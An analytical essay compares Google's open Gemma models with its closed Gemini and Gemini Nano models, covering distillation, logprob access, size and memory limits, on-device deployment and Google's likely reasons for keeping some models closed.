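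A small student usually performs too far below its teacher for this ceiling to matter. If Gemma 2 27B did teach the 9B model, their scores are an example. The 9B model trails on all 17 benchmarks for which the Gemma Team reports both pretrained models, averaging 64.9 to the 27B model's 69.4. It is less than a point behind on SIQA, a test of social common sense, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The gap is 7.1 points on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and 11.6 on the programming test HumanEval. A model with a third of the parameters can store fewer facts, regardless of its teacher. The 9B model also trained on fewer tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

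Researchers had commonly found that small models learn better from smaller teachers, but the Gemma Team suspected that the training runs in those studies had been too short. For Gemma 3, the team trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one over runs of different lengths. The small teacher gave better results in short runs and the large teacher in long ones. The team's explanation is that a worse teacher keeps the student from fitting its training data too closely (a regularising effect), which helps more in a short run than better predictions would.

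Swift and Psounis (2026) show in *KDFP* that distillation may achieve little in a short run. They trained a finished 1.4B model on another 100 million tokens with a 2.8B teacher. The Gemma Team's 2B experiment used 5,000 times as many tokens. The student's average score on their benchmarks was 0.4236 before the training and 0.4232 after it. The average rose to 0.4358 with their own method, which also trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal calculations. The short run may not be the only reason for the poor result, since the teacher was only twice the student's size and the student had already completed its pretraining.

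The method therefore suits a company like Google, which has very large models to use as teachers and can afford to train on trillions of tokens. A university group with access to the same teacher but a small training budget might get better results from a weaker teacher.

### What outsiders can learn from a closed model

Distillation gives a student model some of its teacher's ability without copying the teacher's weights, which nobody could reconstruct from the student's. If Gemini is the teacher, Google can release part of what Gemini has learned in a model that anyone may download, while keeping Gemini closed.

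Outsiders can learn from Gemini only through its answers. Swift and Psounis call this black-box distillation and note that it is the only option when the teacher model is proprietary. They cite the chat models Alpaca and Vicuna as successes. But a student model learns fine gradations more slowly from answers than from a full set of probabilities. Google's terms also forbid customers from using Gemini's output to build rival models.

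For a time, Google sold a partial view of the probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explained how customers could see them for each token Gemini wrote and for up to 20 alternatives. In one example, Gemini classified a lukewarm comment about a restaurant. Its probabilities, converted from logarithms, were 97.9% for "Neutral", 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative".

Twenty alternatives are far fewer than the 256 scores that Google sampled for Gemma 3, but most of the probability usually falls on a few tokens. The bigger obstacle to copying the method was probably that Google supplied probabilities only for text that Gemini wrote. To get predictions for every position in an existing document, a customer would have had to send the document repeatedly, one token longer each time. Dong built a small autocomplete demonstration this way. Doing this for a trillion tokens of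 training text would take a trillion paid requests.

Google has since removed even this access to probabilities from its newer models. In a thread on its developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests for probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail. In another thread on the forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether the change was deliberate. The reply was that the service was working as intended and that the probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models", with no reason given. Google may have made the change to stop competitors from distilling Gemini, or because of some technical difficulty.

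Google lets selected customers distil Gemini, but only into another closed model. In the early-access service that Google Cloud describes, the teacher is Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The student learns from the teacher's answers and raw reasoning. A customer can supply up to 50,000 prompts and request up to five answers to each, with a limit of 24,000 tokens per answer. That allows at most 6 billion tokens of training data, while even the smallest Gemma 3 model trained on 2 trillion. The service does not offer a Gemma model as a student, though Google could presumably add one if it wanted customers to be able to take the resulting model elsewhere. This arrangement fits the commercial explanation for the boundary better than the hardware one, since a customer with a small open model would have less reason to keep paying for Gemini.

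An open model has none of these restrictions. Anyone who downloads Gemma 4 31B can read its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position of any text, along with its internal calculations. Both academic teams used open teachers in this way. Zhang and Li used Qwen models of up to 32B parameters, and Swift and Psounis used a Pythia model. The size limit on Gemma therefore also limits how large a Google model outsiders can use this way. They can still use stronger teachers, because other companies have published models many times larger.

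Distillation also makes limiting a model's size a poor way to limit its ability. A company that wants its open models to fit on one chip can keep them at about 30 billion parameters and still improve them by using a better teacher. If it also wanted to protect its paid models or keep a dangerous ability from the public, it would have to monitor what the open models can do rather than rely on their parameter count.

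Gemma's progress depends partly on models that Google does not release. If Google improves the teacher model, it can produce a better Gemma model of the same size. People who download Gemma can alter it freely, but they could not repeat its training even if Google published all the training text, because they do not have the teacher.

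## Gemma 3 and the Gemini models it was measured against

Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025 with several abilities it had left out of the first two generations. Three of the four models, the 4B, 12B and 27B, accept images as well as text and have a context window of 128,000 tokens, 16 times as long as Gemma 2's. The 1B model accepts only text and has a window of 32,000 tokens. Google also added support for more languages but kept the largest model at 27 billion parameters.

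### Images, languages and longer texts

In the three larger models, a vision encoder with 417 million parameters turns each picture into 256 tokens, which the language model processes with the text. The full context window has room for about 500 pictures. The encoder works on squares of 896 by 896 pixels, so small print can become illegible. To avoid this, the software can cut a picture into several squares and encode each one separately. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, this raised the pretrained 27B model's score on questions about infographics from 59.4 to 76.4. Adding the encoder would have made the 1B model about 40% larger, which is probably why Google left it out.

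Google trained Gemma 3 on more non-English text than it used for Gemma 2. Farabet and Warkentin advertised "out-of-the-box" support for over 35 languages and pretraining in more than 140. On a version of the MMLU exam in 15 languages, Gemma 3 27B scored 75.1%, up from 68.6% for Gemma 2 27B.

The Gemma Team saved memory on long texts by limiting five of every six layers to the most recent 1,024 tokens and having only the sixth attend to the whole window. This barely affected prediction quality in its tests. The team also avoided much of the computation needed to train on long texts by using sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of pretraining and extending the window to 128,000 at the end.

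The models perform worse when the input extends into the stretched part of the context window. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, the tuned 27B model scored 91.1% with 32,000 tokens and 66.0% with 128,000. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the predictions deteriorated rapidly, so stretching the window this way could not have given Gemma a million-token window like Gemini's.

### What Gemini 2.0 still had alone

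Google expanded the Gemini 2.0 family in February 2025 (Google, 2025), five weeks before it released Gemma 3. Flash, the main model for developers, and Flash-Lite, a cheaper one, both had a context window of one million tokens. An experimental Pro model had a window of two million, about 16 times Gemma 3's limit.

Flash also accepts audio and video files, according to Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025). Gemma 3 has no audio input. The difference in video is smaller, because Gemma 3 can handle a short clip as a series of still pictures. The Gemma Team tested this with 16 frames spread evenly over each clip, or about one every four seconds in a one-minute clip. The 27B model correctly answered 58.1% of the multiple-choice questions in one set.

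Gemma 3 produces only text, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash could also generate images. Google gave this feature to selected testers in December 2024 and opened it to developers on the day Gemma 3 came out, as Kampf and Brichtova (2025) announced in *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation*. It was still experimental in April 2025. Early testers could also generate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Google's *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*.

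Google also kept its thinking models closed. *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) describes Flash Thinking Experimental as a variant that "reasons before answering". On the day Gemma 3 launched, a Hacker News reader asked whether it would have a thinking version. Alek Andreev, one of Gemma's technical leads, replied that it was a very interesting area but that the team had nothing to announce, according to a copy of the thread posted by the user simonw (2025). By then anyone could download DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model that scored slightly above Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena. Withholding a thinking version of Gemma did little to keep the technique from the public, so danger is unlikely to be the reason for the delay.

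### The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro

The abstract of the Gemma 3 report calls the 27B model "comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro across benchmarks". The report's results support this for some abilities but not others. The table below adds Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose scores come from Google's model card. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
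|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 89.0 | 77.9 | 86.5 | 86.8 | 91.8 |
| HiddenMath (unpublished problems) | 60.3 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 65.2 |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 54.4 | 45.6 | 54.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 36.0 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 64.9 | 62.3 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| Global MMLU-Lite (15 languages) | 75.1 | 73.7 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
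| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 79.1 |
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a supplied document) | 74.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 51.0 | 59.1 | 51.5 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 10.0 | 8.6 | 24.9 | 21.7 | 44.3 |

Gemma 3 27B beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on both mathematics tests. Its lead was wider on HiddenMath, which experts wrote for Google and kept off the web, than on MATH, where the lead might be due to problems that had leaked into the training data. The Gemma Team acknowledges this risk for benchmarks in general. The two models tied on database queries, and Gemma was only a point behind on images, which no general Gemma model could process a year earlier.

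The claim fails for science and factual recall. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, guessing would score about 25%, and Gemma's margin over guessing was about half that of 1.5 Pro. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without a search engine, Gemma scored well under half as much as 1.5 Pro and less than a quarter as much as 2.0 Pro.

Gemini 1.5 Flash would have been a better comparison. Gemma 3 27B beat it on seven of the ten tests, and Gemma's average of 56.8 is closer to 1.5 Flash's 54.7 than to 1.5 Pro's 61.4. The newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro both beat Gemma on all ten tests.

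### Why small models store fewer facts

A model can work out the answer to an equation, but it has to store a fact such as the year a particular museum opened in its parameters. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that even if a model can narrow a founding date to about 500 plausible years, picking the right one takes another 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Better training cannot reduce that number. A method for solving equations, however, takes up space once and applies to any number of problems, and better training can fit it into fewer parameters.

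*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models can store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, based on experiments with controlled sets of facts. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random data instead and estimated about 3.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 27B model could hold 54 billion bits, or 6.75 gigabytes, of factual knowledge.

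*Physics of Language Models* estimates that, at 2 bits per parameter, even a 7B model has room for all of English Wikipedia and the textbooks. But models reach that rate only for facts that appear about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they store about 1 bit per parameter, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Many facts appear on the web much less often than that, and they compete for space with everything else in trillions of tokens. Larger models retain more of these rare facts.

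Li measured this by testing 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on increasingly obscure questions. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models showed no detectable advantage over older ones of the same size.

The Gemma models follow the same pattern. The next table lists them by size, and the two generations alternate after the first row.

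| Model | SimpleQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.3% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.3% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.2% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.0% | 89.0% |

Factual recall improves with each increase in model size, regardless of generation. Math performance depends much more on generation, so much so that the 1B Gemma 3 model nearly matches the 9B Gemma 2 model. At 27B, Gemma 3 scores 33 points higher than Gemma 2 on MATH but less than one point higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

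Limiting an open model's size therefore restricts its knowledge more than its reasoning, even with a much larger teacher. Users can partly make up for the missing knowledge by supplying documents or connecting the model to a search engine. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.9% on FACTS Grounding, where the facts are in the prompt.

### A free model ranked above a paid one

The Gemma Team received the model's first Arena scores on 8 March, four days before the release. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

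| Model | Weights | Arena score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | Closed | 1384 | 1379–1390 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | Closed | 1380 | 1374–1385 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 1363 | 1357–1371 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 1357 | 1352–1363 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 1338 | 1329–1346 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Closed | 1308 | 1303–1313 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 1302 | 1299–1305 |
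| Gemma 2 27B | Open | 1220 | 1218–1223 |

Gemma 3 27B scored 30 points above Flash-Lite, so people should prefer its answers in about 54 of every 100 votes between the two. Flash-Lite had become generally available on 25 February, as Willison (2025) noted in *Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite*, and Google released Gemma 3 for free two weeks later.

Style may explain part of Gemma's lead. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick write that Gemini 2.0 Flash gives concise answers by default to reduce cost, and that a wordier style produces better results in chat. If Flash-Lite has the same default, it was at a disadvantage with Arena voters. Flash-Lite beat Gemma on seven of the ten benchmarks, with more than twice Gemma's score on SimpleQA.

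The ranking suggests that Google either had no strict rule against an open model being better than its cheapest paid one, or did not judge quality by Arena votes. A looser commercial explanation is still possible, because Flash-Lite had a million-token window, knew more facts and was very cheap. Willison's *Gemini 2.0 is now available to everyone* lists its price as 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $10.50, so few small customers could have saved money by running Gemma themselves.

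Many of the people who download Gemma may not be potential Gemini customers. A commenter in the Hacker News thread, who works with EU companies and governments that have sensitive data, wrote that such organisations often refuse to use a model they don't host themselves. Google would lose little revenue by giving these users a good model, and it might otherwise lose them to a rival. *Google announces its answer to DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) presented Gemma 3 as a response to that competition. Once DeepSeek had published a model that scored slightly above Gemini 2.0 Flash, holding Gemma below Flash-Lite would have protected fewer Gemini sales.

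Risk does not explain why Google kept Flash-Lite closed. The Gemma Team argued, as it had for Gemma 1, that Gemma 3 would add little risk because more powerful models were already available, and Google tested Gemma 3 less thoroughly than its strongest models. Flash-Lite was somewhat better at science than Gemma 3, but the same argument would have applied to Flash-Lite.

Hardware might explain it. Google describes the Gemini 2.0 series as mixture-of-experts models, and Li found that in such models total parameters predict factual knowledge better than the number active at once. Flash-Lite's SimpleQA score suggests that it has more total parameters than Gemma 3 27B, although different training data could also explain the gap. If it does have more parameters, Flash-Lite could be cheap to run in Google's data centres and still be too large for a single card. The ranking has no bearing on the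 legal explanation, since a limit on training computation would not depend on how people vote.

### Memory and the 27B ceiling

Gemma 3 27B's weights take up 54 gigabytes and, like those of Gemma 2 27B, fit on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. The Gemma Team reports that a context of 32,768 tokens brings the total to 72.7 gigabytes, so the context uses 18.7. If a larger model needed the same amount for its context, the accelerator could hold about 30 billion parameters.

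That ceiling is approximate, because the context may need less memory than this. In the team's test with a 2B model, restricting most layers to short windows cut the memory for a context of about this length from 60% of the model's size to under 15%. At 15%, the same accelerator could hold about 35 billion parameters. On either estimate, 27B and the 31B of Gemma 4's largest model are both close to the maximum size that fits at full precision.

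Quantization makes the 27B model small enough for hobbyists to run. At four bits per parameter, its weights shrink to 14.1 gigabytes, and Yvinec and Culliton (2025) write in *Gemma 3 QAT Models* that it fits "comfortably" on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. By the Gemma Team's figures, though, a 32,768-token context would bring the total to 32.8 gigabytes, too much for that card, so its owner may not be able to use most of the model's 128,000-token window.

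When quantized, the 12B model needs 6.6 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes, while the 4B and 1B models need 2.6 and 0.5 gigabytes and can run on phones. Andreev said in the Hacker News thread that choosing sizes was "not an exact science", but that the team looked for sizes that would fit on particular classes of device once quantized. He listed cheap and expensive smartphones, laptops and 16-gigabyte graphics cards, and larger accelerators.

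The models' design supports his account. The Gemma Team rearranged the layers to save memory and trained quantized versions. This work would have been wasted if running on a single card were only a pretext for keeping the models small. Hardware is therefore a real reason for Gemma's sizes, and Google had already given the same reason for Gemma 2.

It is less convincing as the reason the family stops at 27B. Andreev's test was whether a model fits when quantized, and an 80-gigabyte accelerator can hold a quantized model several times the size of Gemma 3 27B. Google could also have added a fifth, larger size for companies with several accelerators while keeping the existing sizes for people with one.

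Google had a marketing reason to keep Gemma small. A chart in the launch announcement showed each model's Arena score and the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators it needed, which was one for Gemma and up to 32 for its competitors. A larger Gemma would have lost that advantage and competed directly with DeepSeek-R1. To match R1's score, it would also have had to outscore Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google was selling as its "workhorse model" for developers.

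## Gemma 3n and Gemini Nano, open and closed models for phones

Two months after Gemma 3, Google previewed Gemma 3n, an open model designed for phones. It released the finished weights on 26 June 2025 in two sizes, E2B and E4B, with 5 billion and 8 billion total parameters. Google already had a closed model for phones, Gemini Nano, which now shares Gemma's design. Gemma 3n and Gemini Nano run on the same kinds of device, so hardware cannot be the reason Google opened one and kept the other closed.

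### How Gemma 3n fits into a phone's memory

A dense model normally needs all its parameters in fast memory, which is limited on a phone and shared with other apps. Gemma 3n keeps a large share of its parameters outside that memory, using a method Google calls per-layer embeddings.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token. Most language models look up one embedding for each token before the first layer, and the later layers work with what the earlier ones pass on. Gemma 3n also stores a small extra embedding of every token for each layer. At each layer, the software fetches the current token's embedding for that layer and adds it in. The full set of extra embeddings is very large, but each step needs only one per layer, so the set can stay in slower memory.

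Gemma 4's phone models use the same method. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 2.34 billion parameters in E2B's per-layer tables, for a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. The software therefore has to fetch only about 9,000 parameters per token, or roughly 256 for each of the model's 35 layers. The core of the model has 1.87 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token.

*Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that the phone's main processor can handle the embedding tables. The AI accelerator's faster memory then has to hold only about 2 billion parameters for E2B, or 4 billion for E4B. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* gives a more exact figure of 1.91 billion for E2B, which also excludes the parts that process images and sound. An app that needs only text can leave those parts unloaded.

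Google advertised that E2B could run in as little as 2 gigabytes of memory and E4B in 3. At two bytes per parameter, 1.91 billion parameters would take up 3.8 gigabytes, so Google must have assumed quantized weights. The tables still need space in the phone's storage.

### A smaller model inside the larger one

E4B contains a complete copy of E2B. Google calls this design MatFormer, short for Matryoshka Transformer, after Russian nesting dolls. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which expands a token's numbers into a longer list, transforms them and shrinks the list again. In Gemma 3n, the expanded list has 16,384 entries at full size and can be cut to 8,192. A developer can make a smaller model by shortening the list in some layers and skipping other layers.

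Removing parts of an ordinary model would damage it, because the remaining parts would have learned to rely on the missing ones. Google avoided this by training both models in the same run, so the inner model learned to predict well by itself and the outer one learned to use the extra parameters.

Google published E2B as a separate download that runs up to twice as fast as E4B, along with a tool for extracting models of sizes between the two. One copy of E4B could in principle switch between the E2B and E4B sizes as a phone became more or less busy, but the software Google released in June 2025 did not yet support this.

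### Audio input and Arena scores

Gemma 3n was the first Gemma model to accept audio. Its audio encoder turns every 160 milliseconds of sound into one token, and the model can transcribe speech or translate it into text in another language. At launch, it accepted clips of up to 30 seconds. The context window did not cause this limit, since a 30-second clip uses fewer than 200 of its 32,000 tokens. Sanseviero and Ballantyne write that the encoder could process recordings of any length after further training on long audio.

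Translation quality varied widely by language. The Gemma Team later tested E4B on speech in seven languages and scored its English translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. E4B averaged 34.7, with 43.7 for Russian and 17.4 for Chinese.

The encoder is based on Google's Universal Speech Model, which the Gemini Team used to feed sound into Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. This kind of audio input took about another 18 months to reach an open Gemma model. Gemma 3 27B had lacked it three months earlier. Memory does not explain the omission, since the encoder has only 680 million parameters and Google fitted it into a model for phones. The Gemma Team may not have had it ready.

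Google reported that E4B was the first model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to score over 1300 on Arena. Its chart placed E4B alongside Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 1302 in March. Arena ratings drift over time, but the score suggests that in ordinary conversation people liked the phone model's answers about as much as those of Google's closed flagship from 2024.

### What Gemini Nano is and how apps use it

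Gemini Nano is the only part of the Gemini family that Google designed to run on users' own devices. The first two versions were a 1.8-billion-parameter model for phones with less memory and a 3.25-billion-parameter model for phones with more. Google distilled both from larger Gemini models and stored them at four bits per parameter, so their weights need about 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes.

Google uses Nano mostly for small tasks with text and images. Google (2024) compared the two original Nano models on two such tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. The smaller model paraphrased text well 44% of the time and the larger one 90%. For suggested replies to messages, the figures were 44% and 82%.

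On Android, Nano is managed by AICore, a system service that Google (2023) introduced with Android 14. AICore keeps one copy of Nano for all the apps on a phone, and apps send requests to AICore through programming tools called ML Kit. At first these tools covered fixed tasks such as summarizing, proofreading and describing images. In *ML Kit's Prompt API*, Chang, Yan and Li (2025) announced a tool that lets developers write their own instructions for Nano. By April 2026, Nano was available on more than 140 million devices.

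AICore also restricts what apps can do. It runs safety filters on requests and answers, according to Google's developer guide *Gemini Nano*. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* adds that each app has a quota and can use the model only while that app is the one open on the screen.

Chrome has its own copy of Nano for desktop computers. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser first tests the computer's graphics processor, then downloads a larger variant, "such as 4B parameters", or a smaller one, "such as 2B". Google's *The Prompt API* lists the requirements as at least 22 gigabytes of free storage and either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory or at least 16 gigabytes of RAM.

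### How much of the design the two families share

Google announced the connection between Gemma 3n and Gemini Nano before it released Gemma 3n. Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) wrote in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* that the "same advanced architecture" would power the next generation of Gemini Nano, and they presented Gemma 3n as a way for developers to try that technology early. Sanseviero and Ballantyne's diagram of the nested models is captioned "MatFormer in Nano V3".

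The next Nano, which Google calls nano-v3, came out on the Pixel 10 in August 2025. In October, Chang, Yan and Li confirmed that it had the same architecture as Gemma 3n and advised developers without a Pixel 10 to test their prompts on Gemma 3n.

Speed tests in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) fit this account. On a Pixel 10 Pro, nano-v3 processed 940 input tokens per second. The previous Nano processed 610 on the same phone, so the gain must have come from the model or its software. Gemma 3n has a feature that would contribute to such a gain. Its upper layers reuse values that a middle layer has already computed for each token, which makes it process input twice as fast as Gemma 3 4B.

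Two models can share an architecture and still have different weights. Google could have trained nano-v3 on different data from Gemma 3n, or with a different teacher model, and its statements about 2025 do not rule this out.

Google described a closer relationship for the next generation, calling Gemma 4 the "base model" for Gemini Nano 4 in April 2026. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists two versions, Nano 4 Fast, based on Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full, based on E4B. A base model is usually one whose weights a developer starts from, so Nano 4 is probably an adapted copy of Gemma 4.

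Google also promised that code written for Gemma 4 would work on Nano 4 without changes. Developers could try Gemma 4 on a phone by choosing "Gemini Nano 4 Fast" from a menu. The differences Google mentions are optimizations for Android devices. It does not say how far the weights of the finished Nano 4 differ from Gemma's. In their talk *Gemini Nano on device*, Google employees Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) claimed only that Nano had the same architecture as Gemma 4.

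Google released the open model first in both generations. It published Gemma 3n about two months before the Pixel 10 went on sale with nano-v3. It published Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the first phones with Nano 4, from Google and Samsung, followed in the summer. If Google were trying to keep Nano's design or abilities from competitors, it would have released the closed model first.

### Weights on a device are not necessarily open

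The weights of most closed models stay on the developer's computers, but Nano's are on millions of phones and laptops, where some users have found them. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* followed up a complaint by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff in May 2026. The reporter found a file of more than 4 gigabytes named "weights.bin" in a Chrome folder and deleted it, but Chrome downloaded it again within minutes. Google replied that since February users had been able to turn the model off in Chrome's settings, which also stops further downloads.

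Nano is closed mainly because of Google's terms and the software around the model. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) forbid Android developers to extract the model's weights, bypass its safety features or use the service to build a competing model. Google's licence for Gemma 4, by contrast, lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the weights.

Google also uses technical measures to make Nano's weights harder to reach on phones, though these protect the weights less than keeping them in a data centre would. Android isolates AICore from most other software. Beebom reported that Nano stops working if the owner unlocks the phone's bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. People unlock it to install modified versions of Android, which could give them access to files that the standard version protects.

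| | Gemini in the cloud | Gemini Nano | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Google's computers | The user's device | Any machine the user chooses |
| Extracting and altering the weights | Users have no access | Google's terms forbid it | Google's licence allows it |
| Safety filters outside the model | Google runs them | Google's software runs them on the device | Users decide whether to add any |
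| Requests pass through Google | Yes | No | Only if the user chooses Google's cloud |
| Google can replace or remove the model | Yes | Yes, through its own software | No |

Nano therefore gives Google some of the control it has over its cloud models. Google can replace the model, and has done so on phones it had already sold. In August 2025, Chang, Huang and Yan tested the Pixel 9 Pro with nano-v2, and Google's current device list puts that phone under nano-v3. But Google cannot watch for misuse by reading requests, because the phone processes them locally and AICore keeps no record of them.

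That control extends only to copies that Google's software manages. If someone extracted a working copy of Nano and shared it, Google could take legal action but could not update or delete the shared copies. Putting a model's weights on users' laptops would therefore be a poor way to keep a dangerous ability from determined attackers.

### Possible reasons for keeping Nano closed

The risk of misuse is a weak reason to keep Nano closed, because Nano is among the least capable Gemini models and Google has released much stronger open models. Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E4B, which scored 58.6% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3%. If Nano 4 performs about as well as E4B, a person looking for help with a weapon would have no reason to extract it from a phone, because they could download the 31B model instead.

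In 2024, Nano had some abilities that Google's open models lacked, and Google withheld them by keeping Nano closed. None of these abilities was plausibly dangerous, and by mid-2025 Google had released open phone models that handled images and sound.

Google cannot be withholding the weights to protect Nano's price either, because developers pay nothing per request. Nano may still help Google sell cloud services, because Google offers developers a tool that uses Nano on phones that have it and sends other requests to Gemini models in the cloud. But developers could still use that tool if Google published Nano's weights, so cloud sales give Google little reason to withhold them.

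Consistency across phones is a better reason for the way Google packages Nano. Gaymond said the models Google ships take up 3 to 4 gigabytes. Ten apps with their own copies would need 30 to 40 gigabytes, but AICore lets them share one copy. Google also tests each new version in every supported language. Where quality falls short, it trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes the model for one task, such as proofreading.

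Updates complicate this arrangement because each new version of the model in Chrome needs new adapters. If outside developers built products directly on the weights, an update could break those products. Chrome discourages this by hiding the version number from web pages. Steiner explained on a developer forum that Google does this on purpose (Ellis and Steiner, 2025).

This explains why Google wants to manage the copy of Nano on each phone, but not why it withholds the weights. Google could publish Nano for download and still update its own copies through AICore. It already does nearly the same with Gemma 4 and Nano 4. Optimizing a model for particular chips doesn't prevent Google from releasing it openly. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a version of the open model Gemma 4 E2B tuned for the Tensor chip in Google's Pixel phones.

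Google's relations with other phone makers may matter more. Abner Li's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* lists the company's conditions for phones that offer Gemini Intelligence, Google's newest set of Android features. A phone must have AICore, nano-v3 or later, at least 12 gigabytes of memory and a flagship chip. The manufacturer must also provide five operating-system upgrades and six years of security updates. Control over Nano could help Google enforce these conditions, because a manufacturer needs Google's cooperation to include Nano.

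The contracts between Google and the manufacturers are not public, so this is a guess. It also has a limit, since any manufacturer can put Gemma 4 E4B on a phone without asking Google. But the manufacturer would not get the Gemini name, the connection to Google's own apps or a model that Google keeps up to date.

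## Gemma 4 and what stayed closed in 2026

The E2B and E4B models behind Gemini Nano 4 are the smallest members of Gemma 4, which Google released on 2 April 2026. Gemma 4 gave Google's open models several abilities that Gemma 3 lacked, including a thinking mode and reliable use of other software. The largest model grew only from 27 billion to 31 billion parameters.

### Five sizes

| Model | Total parameters | Context window | Inputs | Intended machines |
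|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1B | 128K | Text, images, audio | Phones |
| E4B | 8B | 128K | Text, images, audio | Phones |
| 12B | 12B | 256K | Text, images, audio | Laptops |
| 26B A4B | 25.2B | 256K | Text, images | Consumer graphics cards, workstations |
| 31B | 30.7B | 256K | Text, images | Consumer graphics cards, workstations |

All five models produce only text, and users can turn thinking on or off in each. Google was already testing a thinking version of Gemini when it released Gemma 3, so the technique took at least a year to reach its open models.

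Function calling lets a model operate other software. The developer gives the model a list of functions, which the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The developer's program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. In an example from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, a user wants a train ticket to Rome, and the model calls a train-search function with Athens as the origin and Rome as the destination.

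The 256K window can hold the Kalamang grammar manual from Google's 2024 demonstration of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Gemma Team now runs a version of that test on its own models, scoring translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones. The second 128,000 tokens of the window were of little use, at least on this test. With the whole book instead of half, the 31B model's score rose from 52.9 to 54.3 for translation into Kalamang but fell from 48.6 to 46.2 for translation into English. The 26B and 12B models did worse with the whole book in both directions.

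The two largest models lack audio input and, as with Gemma 3 27B, memory does not explain why. The phone models' audio encoder has shrunk to 305 million parameters, so adding it would make the 31B model only about 1% larger. Google may have thought speech mattered less on a workstation than on a phone.

### A 12B model without encoders

The 12B model that Google added to Gemma 4 in June has no image or audio encoders, unlike Gemma 3, Gemma 3n and the other Gemma 4 models.

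The software cuts a picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a square is a list of 6,912 numbers. One matrix multiplication converts that list into an embedding like those the model uses for words, and further numbers mark the square's position in the picture. This step uses 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the vision encoder in the 31B model. The software also cuts sound into 40-millisecond pieces, each with 640 measurements, and converts each piece directly into an embedding. The language model's own layers then do the processing that a separate encoder would otherwise do.

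The design does little or no harm to speech translation. Over the six languages for which the Gemma Team reports both models, the 12B averaged 41.5 BLEU and E4B, which has an audio encoder, averaged 41.0. However, the 12B depends more than the 31B on detailed image input. When the team cut the allowance from 1,120 tokens per image to 280, the 12B's score on infographic questions fell from 88.4 to 58.7, while the 31B's fell from 92.0 to 82.8.

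According to *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for the family, the design lets the model respond to pictures and sound with less delay and lets developers fine-tune all of it in one pass.

### The improvement over Gemma 3

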